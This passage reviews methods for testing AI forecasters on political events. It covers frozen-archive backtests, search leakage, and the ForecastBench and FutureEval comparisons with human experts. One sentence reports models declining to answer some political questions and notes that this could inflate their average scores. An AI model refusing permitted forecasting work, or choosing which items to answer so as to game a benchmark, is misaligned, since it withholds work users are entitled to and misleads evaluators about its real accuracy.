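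This method cannot give a finished model an earlier cutoff, because each date requires training a new model from the beginning. The companies that build the strongest models train them on as much recent text as they can get, so testing how well one of those models forecasts politics requires events from after its cutoff. Sarkar and Vafa ask researchers to at least report results for events before and after the cutoff separately. Lopez-Lira and colleagues want the main analysis to use the later events wherever there are enough of them. When there are only a few, similar accuracy before and after the cutoff is weak evidence that memory did not affect the results, because a small sample can easily hide a large difference.

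## Backtests on recent events with a frozen news archive

The outcome of an event can be public and still be missing from a model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, so without web access the model cannot name the winner of New York's mayoral election that November, Zohran Mamdani. This example comes from *Backtesting with LLMs*, an account of the method by FutureSearch, a company that builds and sells AI forecasters.

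To run a backtest, the tester chooses a question that resolved after the model's cutoff, such as who would win a mayoral race, and a date before the result was known, say 1 October 2025, to treat as the present. The tester gives the model this date and a search tool that returns only pages from before it. The model reads polls and campaign news and gives each candidate a probability. The tester can score the forecast immediately because the result is already known. Some backtests move the date forward during the test. In *FutureSim*, models make forecasts as news articles from January to March 2026 arrive in their original order.

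Researchers could instead ask about events that have not happened yet, but they would have to wait for the answers. As FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains, a developer who changes a forecaster's instructions and enters it in a live tournament waits months for the results, and by then the news, the questions and the competitors have all changed. In FutureSearch's backtest, the old and new versions answer the same 1,907 questions from the same pages within hours, at about $1 a question. The developer can compare the versions question by question, which reduces the effect of question difficulty on the comparison. On about 1,800 questions, FutureSearch measured a difference of 0.010 in score between two systems to within about 0.003. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

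### How FutureSearch made BTF-2

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a backtest of 1,417 yes-or-no questions covering October to December 2025. Most of the questions are political, legal or economic. FutureSearch's software wrote the questions before the answers existed, so hindsight could not influence the wording.

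*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for producing questions. The researchers started with 2,000 recent news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large US companies. For each one, an AI agent (a language model that runs its own web searches and decides what to do next) proposed up to seven question ideas. Another agent turned all 14,073 ideas into precise questions with resolution rules. Further agents graded the questions, and a question needed the top grade for quality, for clarity and for how easily an agent could look up its answer. The researchers then removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

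In January 2026, three agents looked up each answer, and a fourth, running on a different model, stepped in when they disagreed. They resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and cancelled five. An expert forecaster checked 100 questions by hand and found two wrong answers and two more questions that the agents should have cancelled. So a few of the errors attributed to models on this set are probably errors in the answer key. Liptay and colleagues later removed 82 questions that were ambiguous, had doubtful answers, or had answers that someone could have known when the question was posed.

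About 23% of the remaining questions concern regulation and policy, 13% US government, 12% the economy and markets, 11% international security and diplomacy, and 10% court cases. One question is whether the UN Security Council would adopt a Gaza ceasefire resolution without a US veto. Only 29 of the original 1,499 questions were about elections and votes.

On the dataset's release page, FutureSearch lists 385 "yes" and 1,027 "no" answers, which add up to 1,412, not the published total of 1,417. The page's figure of 27.3% for "yes" answers is also a share of 1,412. Elsewhere on the page, FutureSearch mentions that five rows lack a proper research summary, and these may be the missing five. Five rows could change an average Brier score by at most 0.0035.

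### What the agents could read

FutureSearch saved about 10,100 web pages per question on average, and 8.7 million different pages in all. Agents reach them through a tool called RetroSearch. According to FutureSearch, the tool sends the agent's query to the live Google index, drops every page it has no saved copy of, writes new summaries from the saved copies, and returns the list in Google's format.

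According to the release page, saving the pages in advance guarantees no leakage from the future. That may hold for the text of the pages, but their order comes from a present-day search engine. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that later events can push pages to the top. After a parliament passes a bill, for instance, Google may favour old articles that predicted it.

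BTF-2's results give some idea of how much this matters. In one test, Liptay and colleagues had four models each do their own research with RetroSearch. In another, they gave all four the same research summaries, which an agent had compiled from the live web in October 2025. The table shows the models' Brier scores in both tests. A forecaster who gave every question the base rate of 27% would score 0.198.

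| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta (1,300 questions for own research) | 0.165 | 0.163 |

If the search order had leaked much, all four models should have done clearly better with RetroSearch than with the summaries. Only Opus did, so the leak is probably small, though a model that searches more skilfully might benefit more from the leak. The table also shows that Opus owed its lead to its research, since Gemini made better forecasts when both had the same evidence.

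Liptay and colleagues also split each score into parts. With $\bar{o}$ for the share of questions that resolved "yes",

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{refinement} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) .$$

Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. For Opus the sum is 0.005 − 0.073 + 0.198, or 0.130, which matches its score apart from rounding. Grok had the smallest calibration error of the four (0.003) but the worst score, because its refinement was only 0.039.

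### Errors about what politicians want

Because BTF-2 records every search and reasoning step, people can look for the causes of a bad forecast. Liptay and colleagues had expert human forecasters do this for Opus 4.6 on 130 questions. These were the questions on which it scored worst outright or worst relative to a stronger forecaster, which FutureSearch built with methods such as averaging several runs and correcting for known biases. The experts thought most of the 130 forecasts were of high quality, but they found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Some were general forecasting errors, such as relying on a historical pattern after its cause had gone. In the errors about politics and business, the agent mainly misjudged whether leaders would do what they said or overlooked what those leaders stood to gain.

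A Nigerian case illustrates the problem with public statements. In October 2025 the country's university lecturers were on a two-week warning strike, and the question was whether their union would declare another strike, lasting at least a week, before the end of the year. Opus gave this a 72% probability, relying heavily on the union president's warning that the next phase would be "total and there will be no going back". The stronger forecaster gave it 30%, citing the two sides' progress on five of seven demands, the union's usual practice of giving the government several weeks after a warning strike, and the Christmas closure of universities. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December.

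Liptay and colleagues say that Opus did not account for a hedge in the same press conference, where the president said that the union would meet "to decide when to begin" an indefinite strike. This could just as well be another threat. Opus also cited the union's history, in which warning strikes had mostly led to indefinite ones. But it left out the usual grace period and the Christmas closure, which are stronger reasons to doubt the 72% than the hedge is.

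The other case concerns a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse. It had been on the lower house's agenda throughout 2025 without coming to a vote, and Opus gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. The house passed it on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil opened COP30, the UN climate summit. Opus had run 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure, but no searches that mentioned the summit or the climate. In a second run it came across the summit but still gave the bill only 35%. The stronger forecaster gave it 70% and cited the summit as a reason for the government to act.

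It is harder to say how common such errors are, because both ways of choosing the 130 questions used the outcomes and so favour cases in which events went against Opus. If the Nigerian lecturers had walked out again, Opus's 72% forecast would have looked sound. Liptay and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only errors that Opus repeated in a second run, but they did not look for bad reasoning behind successful forecasts. They also concede that their stronger forecaster, which scored 0.119, may be overfitted to these questions, so it is not a neutral standard. Its explanations discussed how the forecast might turn out wrong much more often, but this may be partly because it had to write them in a set structure.

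All four models in this comparison had training cutoffs before October 2025. Liptay and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.7, whose forecasts on BTF-2 they report appeared to draw on knowledge from after October 2025. Its cutoff is January 2026, so its training text covers the whole period in which the questions resolved.

### Why a date filter is not enough

Saving millions of pages is expensive, so many researchers have used a search engine's date filter instead. El Lahib and colleagues found that these filters often fail to exclude pages that reveal the answer. In their study, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, language models wrote 10 to 20 queries per question and graded every page from 0 (nothing useful from after the filter's cutoff date) to 4 (the answer itself). Google returned pages that gave the answer or allowed a strong inference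 about it for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%.

Search results for older questions leaked more often, since pages have had longer to change. For questions from 2021, 46% of Google's results contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages without leaks and 0.244 with no pages at all, so almost all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. The design exaggerates the effect of the leaks in two ways. Every question had at least one page that contained the answer, which would not be true of a normal test. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so the pages it marked as revealing were likely to be the ones that would sway it.

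A date filter can let the outcome through even when a search is repeated after only a short delay. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results that four search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026. When they repeated the queries with date filters after the questions had resolved, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. The questions closed within two weeks, but many pages about such events change as soon as the event is over. A site may replace a match preview with a match report, or an election guide with the results, and keep the original date.

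Further filtering of the search results reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection, after which about 1.5% of the search results still leaked. At that rate, an agent that saw 100 results on a question would see one or two leaked results on average.

Tao and colleagues avoid the problem by saving the search results themselves, in their original order, every two days while a question is open. Using these recordings, they also found that switching search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models they tested. When each model in a comparison searches the web in its own way, the ranking may therefore depend more on the searches than on how well the models understand politics.

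Recording in advance requires planning the test before the events. Wang and colleagues instead build their archive afterwards, from pages that others saved at the time. Their backtest, FABench, has 287 questions, which agents answer as if it were 1 July 2026. Its archive holds Wikipedia articles as they stood on that date and 20.1 million copies of English news pages made by then by Common Crawl, a project that continuously copies websites. The search tool ranks pages using word statistics from the archive alone, so later events cannot affect the order. Agents can also reach the live web, but a reviewing model first checks each page for later information, without access to the question or answer. It withheld 16% of about 302,600 pages.

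All eight models that Wang and colleagues tested forecast better with this archive and the screened web pages than without documents. This makes it less likely that the gains from searching reported earlier were entirely due to leaks. The best model's error was still only about 31% lower than the error from always answering 50%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer a few questions, mostly political ones, and Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered. A tester interested in politics would have to count such refusals separately, because a model could improve its average by declining the hardest races.

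### Faults in the questions themselves

A backtest can go wrong even with a perfect archive. Paleka and colleagues list pitfalls in the questions, the models and the scoring as well as the search, and each has a political version. The table lists the pitfalls with their remedies.

| Fault | Political example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The presence of a question reveals its answer | "Will the president leave office before 2030?" can have an answer in 2026 only if it is "yes" | Use only questions for which either answer could be known by the time of the test |
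| Someone wrote the questions from later news | A report that a minister resigned leads to a question about that minister, while nobody writes one about the ministers who stayed | Write questions that people could plausibly have asked at the time |
| Search results contain or reflect later events | A search limited to January–September 2024 found a page on the Nobel Peace Prize of Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese survivors' group, announced that October | Search a dated archive with a simple or old ranking method |
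| A model knows events after its stated cutoff | GPT-4o gave the date of the Biden–Xi meeting of November 2023 | Leave a margin of a few months |
| A model copies human forecasts | It finds the market price for a Senate race | Measure the improvement on the human forecast |
| One event decides many answers | The 2024 presidential election affected questions about student loans and much else in 2025 | Test over several separate periods |
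| The topics are narrow | Half the questions in one set came from a database of armed conflicts | Write questions on a chosen range of topics |
| The score misleads | A test full of unlikely coups gives nearly everyone a good Brier score | Report several measures |

Questions written from later news are a particular problem because they are easy to produce in bulk. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, and in detail. A question about whether a named official will resign over a named scandal by Friday reveals that there is a scandal. Paleka and colleagues examined the questions in Daily Oracle, which Dai and colleagues generated from news articles, and found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such shortcuts. They estimate, by subjective judgment, that over 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked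 beforehand. The language models that Dai and colleagues tested averaged at most about 65% on these questions, so they evidently did not fully use the shortcuts.

Copying is hard to prevent in politics because the press reports forecasts of every important election. A model that repeats a market's price will match the market's accuracy without analysing anything. Paleka and colleagues would give the model the old price and measure how much the model's forecast improves on it. This would show whether the model adds anything to what a campaign or ministry could already look up. Wang and colleagues and Tao and colleagues instead hide the market's price to test whether the model can reach a good forecast by itself, but articles that quote other forecasts may still get through.

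When developers train models on settled questions, the answer to one question can also reveal the answer to another. Once a model has learned who won a general election, it knows who won the primaries, so any later training question about the primaries teaches it nothing about forecasting. Putting the questions in date order only partly solves this, because the model then practises only short-range forecasts.

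Paleka and colleagues argue that these faults make published results hard to trust, but they do not claim to have shown that any particular result would be worse without the faults.

### Hindcast and WorldFork

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the web with the discussion site Reddit. Its archive consists of 18.3 million posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, which a separate project copied when users posted them. For each Polymarket question, the pretended date is the day before the market closed, or the last day of the archive if that was earlier. Whatever the agent asks for, the database returns only text written before the pretended date, and it ranks posts without using a live search engine. This removes both updated pages and the ranking problem in BTF-2, except that the recent language model that ranks the posts may have been trained on later information.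 The market's price on the pretended date serves as a human forecast for comparison.

Ye and colleagues tested nine models with downloadable weights, all older than the markets in the test. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179. On sports and awards, searching corrected more answers than it spoiled, but on elections and politics it spoiled seven more than it corrected across the runs of eight models combined. Ye and colleagues think that agents mistake enthusiasm for evidence. Their clearest example is the music charts, where fans' posts led agents to predict that a song would reach number one, although most songs never do. Supporters of a losing candidate may mislead a model in the same way, but a difference of seven answers is too small to establish that.

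The choice of markets may make the agents look better than they are. Ye and colleagues kept only markets that Reddit had covered well. To judge coverage, they used a model that knew each market's result and looked for posts supporting it, which could favour markets on which Reddit users were right. They also balanced the set. Of the markets they started from, 83% resolved "no", but 106 of the 216 they kept resolved "yes". A forecaster who rightly expects dramatic events to be rare would lose that advantage in the balanced set.

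Hindcast protects only against leaks through documents. Ye and colleagues say that the test can keep adding questions newer than models' training data because markets keep resolving, but their archive stops in January 2026. For a question about the November 2026 US midterm elections, an agent would have only posts more than nine months old unless someone extended the archive.

In *WorldFork*, by Wen and Gui, a model receives a description of a situation, writes several branching versions of what might happen next, and adds up the weight of the branches that end in each outcome. Readers can see from the branches which assumptions produced the probability. On 24 past events with identifying details removed, branching improved the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. The first score is worse than always answering 50% would get, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Branching did better on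 17 of the 24 events, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui call the numbers descriptive only and say that removing identifying details only partly controls leakage. The backtest had no frozen archive or cutoff to rule out the possibility that the model recognised the events.

### How soon a backtest expires

A clean backtest shows how accurately a model would have forecast a set of real events from the pages available at the time, and allows fair comparison between models. FutureSearch says that forecasters ranked in a similar order on live questions and on its first backtest, introduced in *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025). However, a good result on one quarter's events may not carry over to the next. The questions in BTF-2 all come from the autumn of 2025, when a US government shutdown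 stopped the publication of some official data. Developers can also overfit a forecaster by repeatedly adjusting it to one set of questions, so FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test.

Existing backtests have too few election questions to compare models on elections alone. On all of BTF-2, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by 0.012, with a margin of error of about 0.01. On 29 election questions of similar difficulty, the margin of error would be about 0.07, twice the gap between the best and worst of the four models.

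New models make a backtest unusable within months. The questions in Wildman and colleagues' backtest date from 2025, and by April 2026 most leading models had later cutoffs. BTF-2's last questions resolved in December 2025, and the paper that presented it in April 2026 had to exclude Opus 4.7. BTF-2's successor, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions with pretended dates in late April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5, which is on the BTF-3 leaderboard, has a cutoff of May 2026.

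FutureSearch therefore looked for signs that Opus 5 knew the outcomes. It asked the model about five events from May, including the first round of Colombia's presidential election, and it got none right. Its lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, where memory would have increased it. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models. These checks would detect firm memories more easily than vague ones, which can affect a forecast without making it near-certain. FutureSearch also acknowledges that a model with more recent knowledge of the news may search more effectively, even if it has never seen an outcome.

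The newest Claude models have training text up to June 2026, so they may have read the answers to BTF-3 questions that resolved by then. FABench's date of 1 July falls just after that cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues recommend a margin of a few months. Wang and colleagues can generate a new set of questions for any later date that their news archive covers, but they must wait for the events to happen. Makers of a backtest like BTF-2 must also have saved the pages while the questions were open.

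## Live forecasting tournaments

In a live test, forecasters submit their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, so the tester doesn't need a frozen archive or a margin after the training cutoff. However, results take a long time to arrive and, as in backtests, a model may copy other people's forecasts. Both problems affect ForecastBench, a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, a series run by Metaculus. Each compares AI systems with people with excellent forecasting records.

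### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates with public data from ACLED (a conflict database), FRED and DBnomics (economic databases), Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The other half are market questions, taken from the forecasting sites Polymarket (which uses real money), Manifold (which uses play money), Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel between June and September 2025. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between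 a week and ten years ahead.

Karger and colleagues classed only 335 of the 6,402 questions in the original pool as politics and governance, all of them market questions. Another 3,353 were about security and defence, but 3,220 of those came from ACLED. Predicting whether a monthly count of riots will rise mostly requires knowing the usual count and how much it varies, which is a different skill from judging whether a government will fall.

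The organisers fix each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due. With each market question, they supply the site's probability from that day. This is a price on Polymarket and an average of users' forecasts on Metaculus, but "the price" below refers to both. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves too little time for people to answer them all by hand. Teams may use web searches, several models at once, or any other aid. The organisers also run ordinary models without such aids, and they provide the price in only some of these runs.

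Karger and colleagues collected human forecasts on 200 of the questions in July 2024, from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Each superforecaster answered at least 20 questions over nine days, working alone for about the first half and then seeing and discussing the others' forecasts. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, and the median of their forecasts is the group's forecast. They also saw market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

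People who answered questions in 2024 and systems that answered others in 2026 can't be compared on plain Brier scores, because one set may have been harder. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question in the main tournament, this is the squared error of the price $p$ on the day the forecasts were due:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (f-o)^2 - (p-o)^2 .$$

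Suppose the market gives a candidate 80% and a forecaster gives 70%. If the candidate wins, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.04, or 0.05. If the candidate loses, it is 0.49 − 0.64, or −0.15. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. If the event's real probability is $q$, the forecaster's probability is $f$ and the market's is $p$, the expected adjusted score is $(f-q)^2 - (p-q)^2$. The term $q(1-q)$, which makes some questions harder than others for everyone, cancels. A forecaster who repeats the market price on the due date scores exactly zero.

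Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from the scores. They fit a model in which each score is the sum of the forecaster's general level and the question's difficulty. Models that took part over a long period answered both the 2024 questions and later ones, which lets the organisers compare the superforecasters, who answered the 2024 questions, with newer systems that did not. Dataset and market questions each count for half of the overall score.

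### Results from 2024 to July 2026

In the first results, superforecasters were clearly ahead of every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, scored about the same as the public. The table gives Brier scores on the 200 questions that people answered.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
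| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given prices and current data values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given neither | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The extra information helped Claude only on the market questions, where it included the market price. Even that benefit may be overstated, because many of the market questions had not resolved, and Karger and colleagues provisionally scored those against the crowd's latest forecast, which favours forecasts close to the crowd's. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, so at least 19 of the 76 in these first results must have been scored this way. Adding news articles to the prompt did not improve the models' forecasts.

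By October 2025 the gap between the best model and the superforecasters was smaller. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear projection had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

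GPT-4.5 ranked first on the market questions, ahead of several newer models, but Bastani and colleagues found that it was largely copying the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning before it settles on a probability. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters.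 The p-value is the probability of a gap in accuracy at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis is true.

| Submission | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two submissions | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A high p-value does not prove equality, because with wide margins of error a system somewhat worse than the superforecasters could easily produce a p-value of 0.14. Cassi AI's figure is more persuasive because its system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The institute describes the evidence as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

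### The dispute over the human forecasts

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. The company objected that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. It added that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news arrives. It also cited experiments in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

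The 2024 exercise had a group stage, so the complaint about teamwork is only partly right. But that stage lasted a few days, and some questions had only three forecasters. The result is a fair comparison for a single forecast made by a deadline, which is all the AI systems submit. It does not show how an AI system would compare with a team that follows an election campaign for months.

The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because comparing them with current systems requires a long chain of inference. On market questions, the institute compares the superforecasters' margin over the market in 2024 with a system's margin over the market in 2026. That works if markets were about equally hard to beat in both periods. An equal margin in 2026 is more impressive if prices have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, and less impressive if the newer markets are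 thinner and less accurate. The institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment also criticises the questions. The institute values market questions because they require judgment about one-off events, but two of its examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could largely answer both from sports and climate databases. Good Judgment proposes that public officials and businesses nominate the topics. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection is serious for readers interested in politics, and new human forecasts on the same kinds of question would not address it.

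A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with a crowd's median favours the crowd, since the median usually beats most of the crowd's members. This complaint applies to GPT-4.5, but less to Cassi AI's system, which combines several models.

The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with revised dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values instead of yes or no. The round's results were apparently not out by late November. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people. At that time, the evidence from ForecastBench was still the July post.

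### What copying the price earns

Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or lean on market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined this in August with 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. ForecastBench publishes its scores as a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

$$\text{index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted score} + C}\right)$$

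$C$ is the average difficulty of the market questions, about 0.077 in August 2026. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. The price that ForecastBench supplies is ten days older and a little less accurate, so a forecaster who submitted it would have an index of 70.93. The table compares that index with other scores on market questions and gives the corresponding Brier scores.

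| Forecaster | Brier Index | Corresponding Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copy of the supplied price | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Nearly all the success of ForecastBench's own models on these questions came from the price. Without it, they did hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. Their adjustments to the price, when they had it, made their forecasts worse on balance. These models had no web search, so 51.5 is too low an estimate for a system that can read the news, but it is a reason to be cautious about a chatbot that answers from memory.

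Dominus then tested each of 527 entries against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Before the correction, two entries looked significantly better, Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might have no real advantage or disadvantage, and chance alone would make about two of those look significantly better.

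Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the comparison group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi AI, which attracted attention by leading a table based partly on the same questions.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the tests use ForecastBench's adjusted score, which is based on the more accurate price from ten days later. An entry that copied the supplied price perfectly would have an expected adjusted score of about 0.008 instead of zero, and could be among the 442. The later price is the right standard for teams that can look up the latest price themselves, but it is too strict for models that saw only the old one. The 527 entries also seem to include ForecastBench's own runs of ordinary models,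 many of them old, so the count is weak evidence about the best systems. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than a copy of the supplied price would have.

The leaders' margins over the market may be too large to last. Under the formula for the expected adjusted score, a forecaster's expected margin cannot exceed the market's own average squared error. Cassi AI's margin of 0.022 would therefore mean that prices were typically at least 15 percentage points away from the best possible estimate. That is a large error for a set in which half the prices were within five points of 0% or 100%. Either some of these markets are poor predictors or part of the margin is luck, and the margin's 95% interval, from 0.006 to 0.040, is wide enough that luck could account for much of it.

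A system can match the superforecasters and still fail to beat the market, if neither improves much on the market price. Dominus suggests that ForecastBench draw a line on its leaderboard at the score earned by copying that price.

Scores on this index from different dates are not comparable either. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Newer questions had raised the average difficulty, which raised $C$.

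### FutureEval's professionals and bots

Metaculus prevents one form of copying by hiding the human forecasts. In each season of FutureEval, developers enter bots, programs that research and answer questions without human help, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions that resolved between January and May, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots with the best record on the questions the professionals did not answer, so no bot could be selected because of luck on the shared questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. Bots could still search the web and might find market prices for similar events.

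Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 80%, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 79.8%.

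The scores in the table come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and, for the latest season, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The approximate interval for that season is derived from the p-value Wilson gives.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
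| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

For a year the bots showed no clear progress against the professionals. Most of the gap then disappeared between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The intervals for those two seasons do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the change, although the questions were different. The further change in the summer was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). The summer's difference of 0.26 points does not establish which team was better (two-sided p = 0.935), and the data are consistent with a true lead of several points for either side.

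These results also made one of Good Judgment's arguments out of date. In July 2026, the company pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. The spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), appeared later, on 2 September.

The near-tie was between two teams, and individual bots were further behind. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot on the shared questions. The professionals' team also did better than the bots' team on 64% of the questions, but the bots' team often won by larger margins. In the summer, four professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Adding weaker bots to a team made it worse. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

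A standard model with a simple prompt is no longer enough to reach the top of Metaculus's bot tournament. Metaculus enters its own bots, each of which gives one model a news summary and the same short instructions. One of these bots won in the first quarter of 2025, but in the spring of 2026 the best of them, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, finished outside the top ten. That season's winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of news search in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems. The tournament results may therefore not apply to an ordinary chatbot's answer about an election.

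### Accuracy on political questions

FutureEval includes questions on politics, geopolitics and elections, but Metaculus breaks down its comparison of bots with professionals by question format, not by subject. In the spring, the bots trailed the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but led on numerical ones (+3.47). Questions about who will win an election are usually yes-or-no or multiple-choice. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may be due to chance.

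ForecastBench's comparisons with superforecasters are likewise broken down only by question type, dataset or market. About one in six market questions in the original pool was about politics and governance. If the same share holds for the 57 resolved market questions that superforecasters answered, only about ten of those were about politics. Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench is therefore very weak evidence that a model can match them on politics.

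*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) does report results by subject, though from a backtest. Karkar and Chopra selected 25 questions on each of six subjects from prediction sites. The questions were from January to July 2025, after the cutoffs of the models tested. The models answered first from memory and then with up to ten news extracts published before the question was created. Karkar and Chopra removed later articles that the search had let through. The table shows the Brier scores of two of their four models.

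| Subject | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Politics | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Entertainment | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Finance | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sports | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

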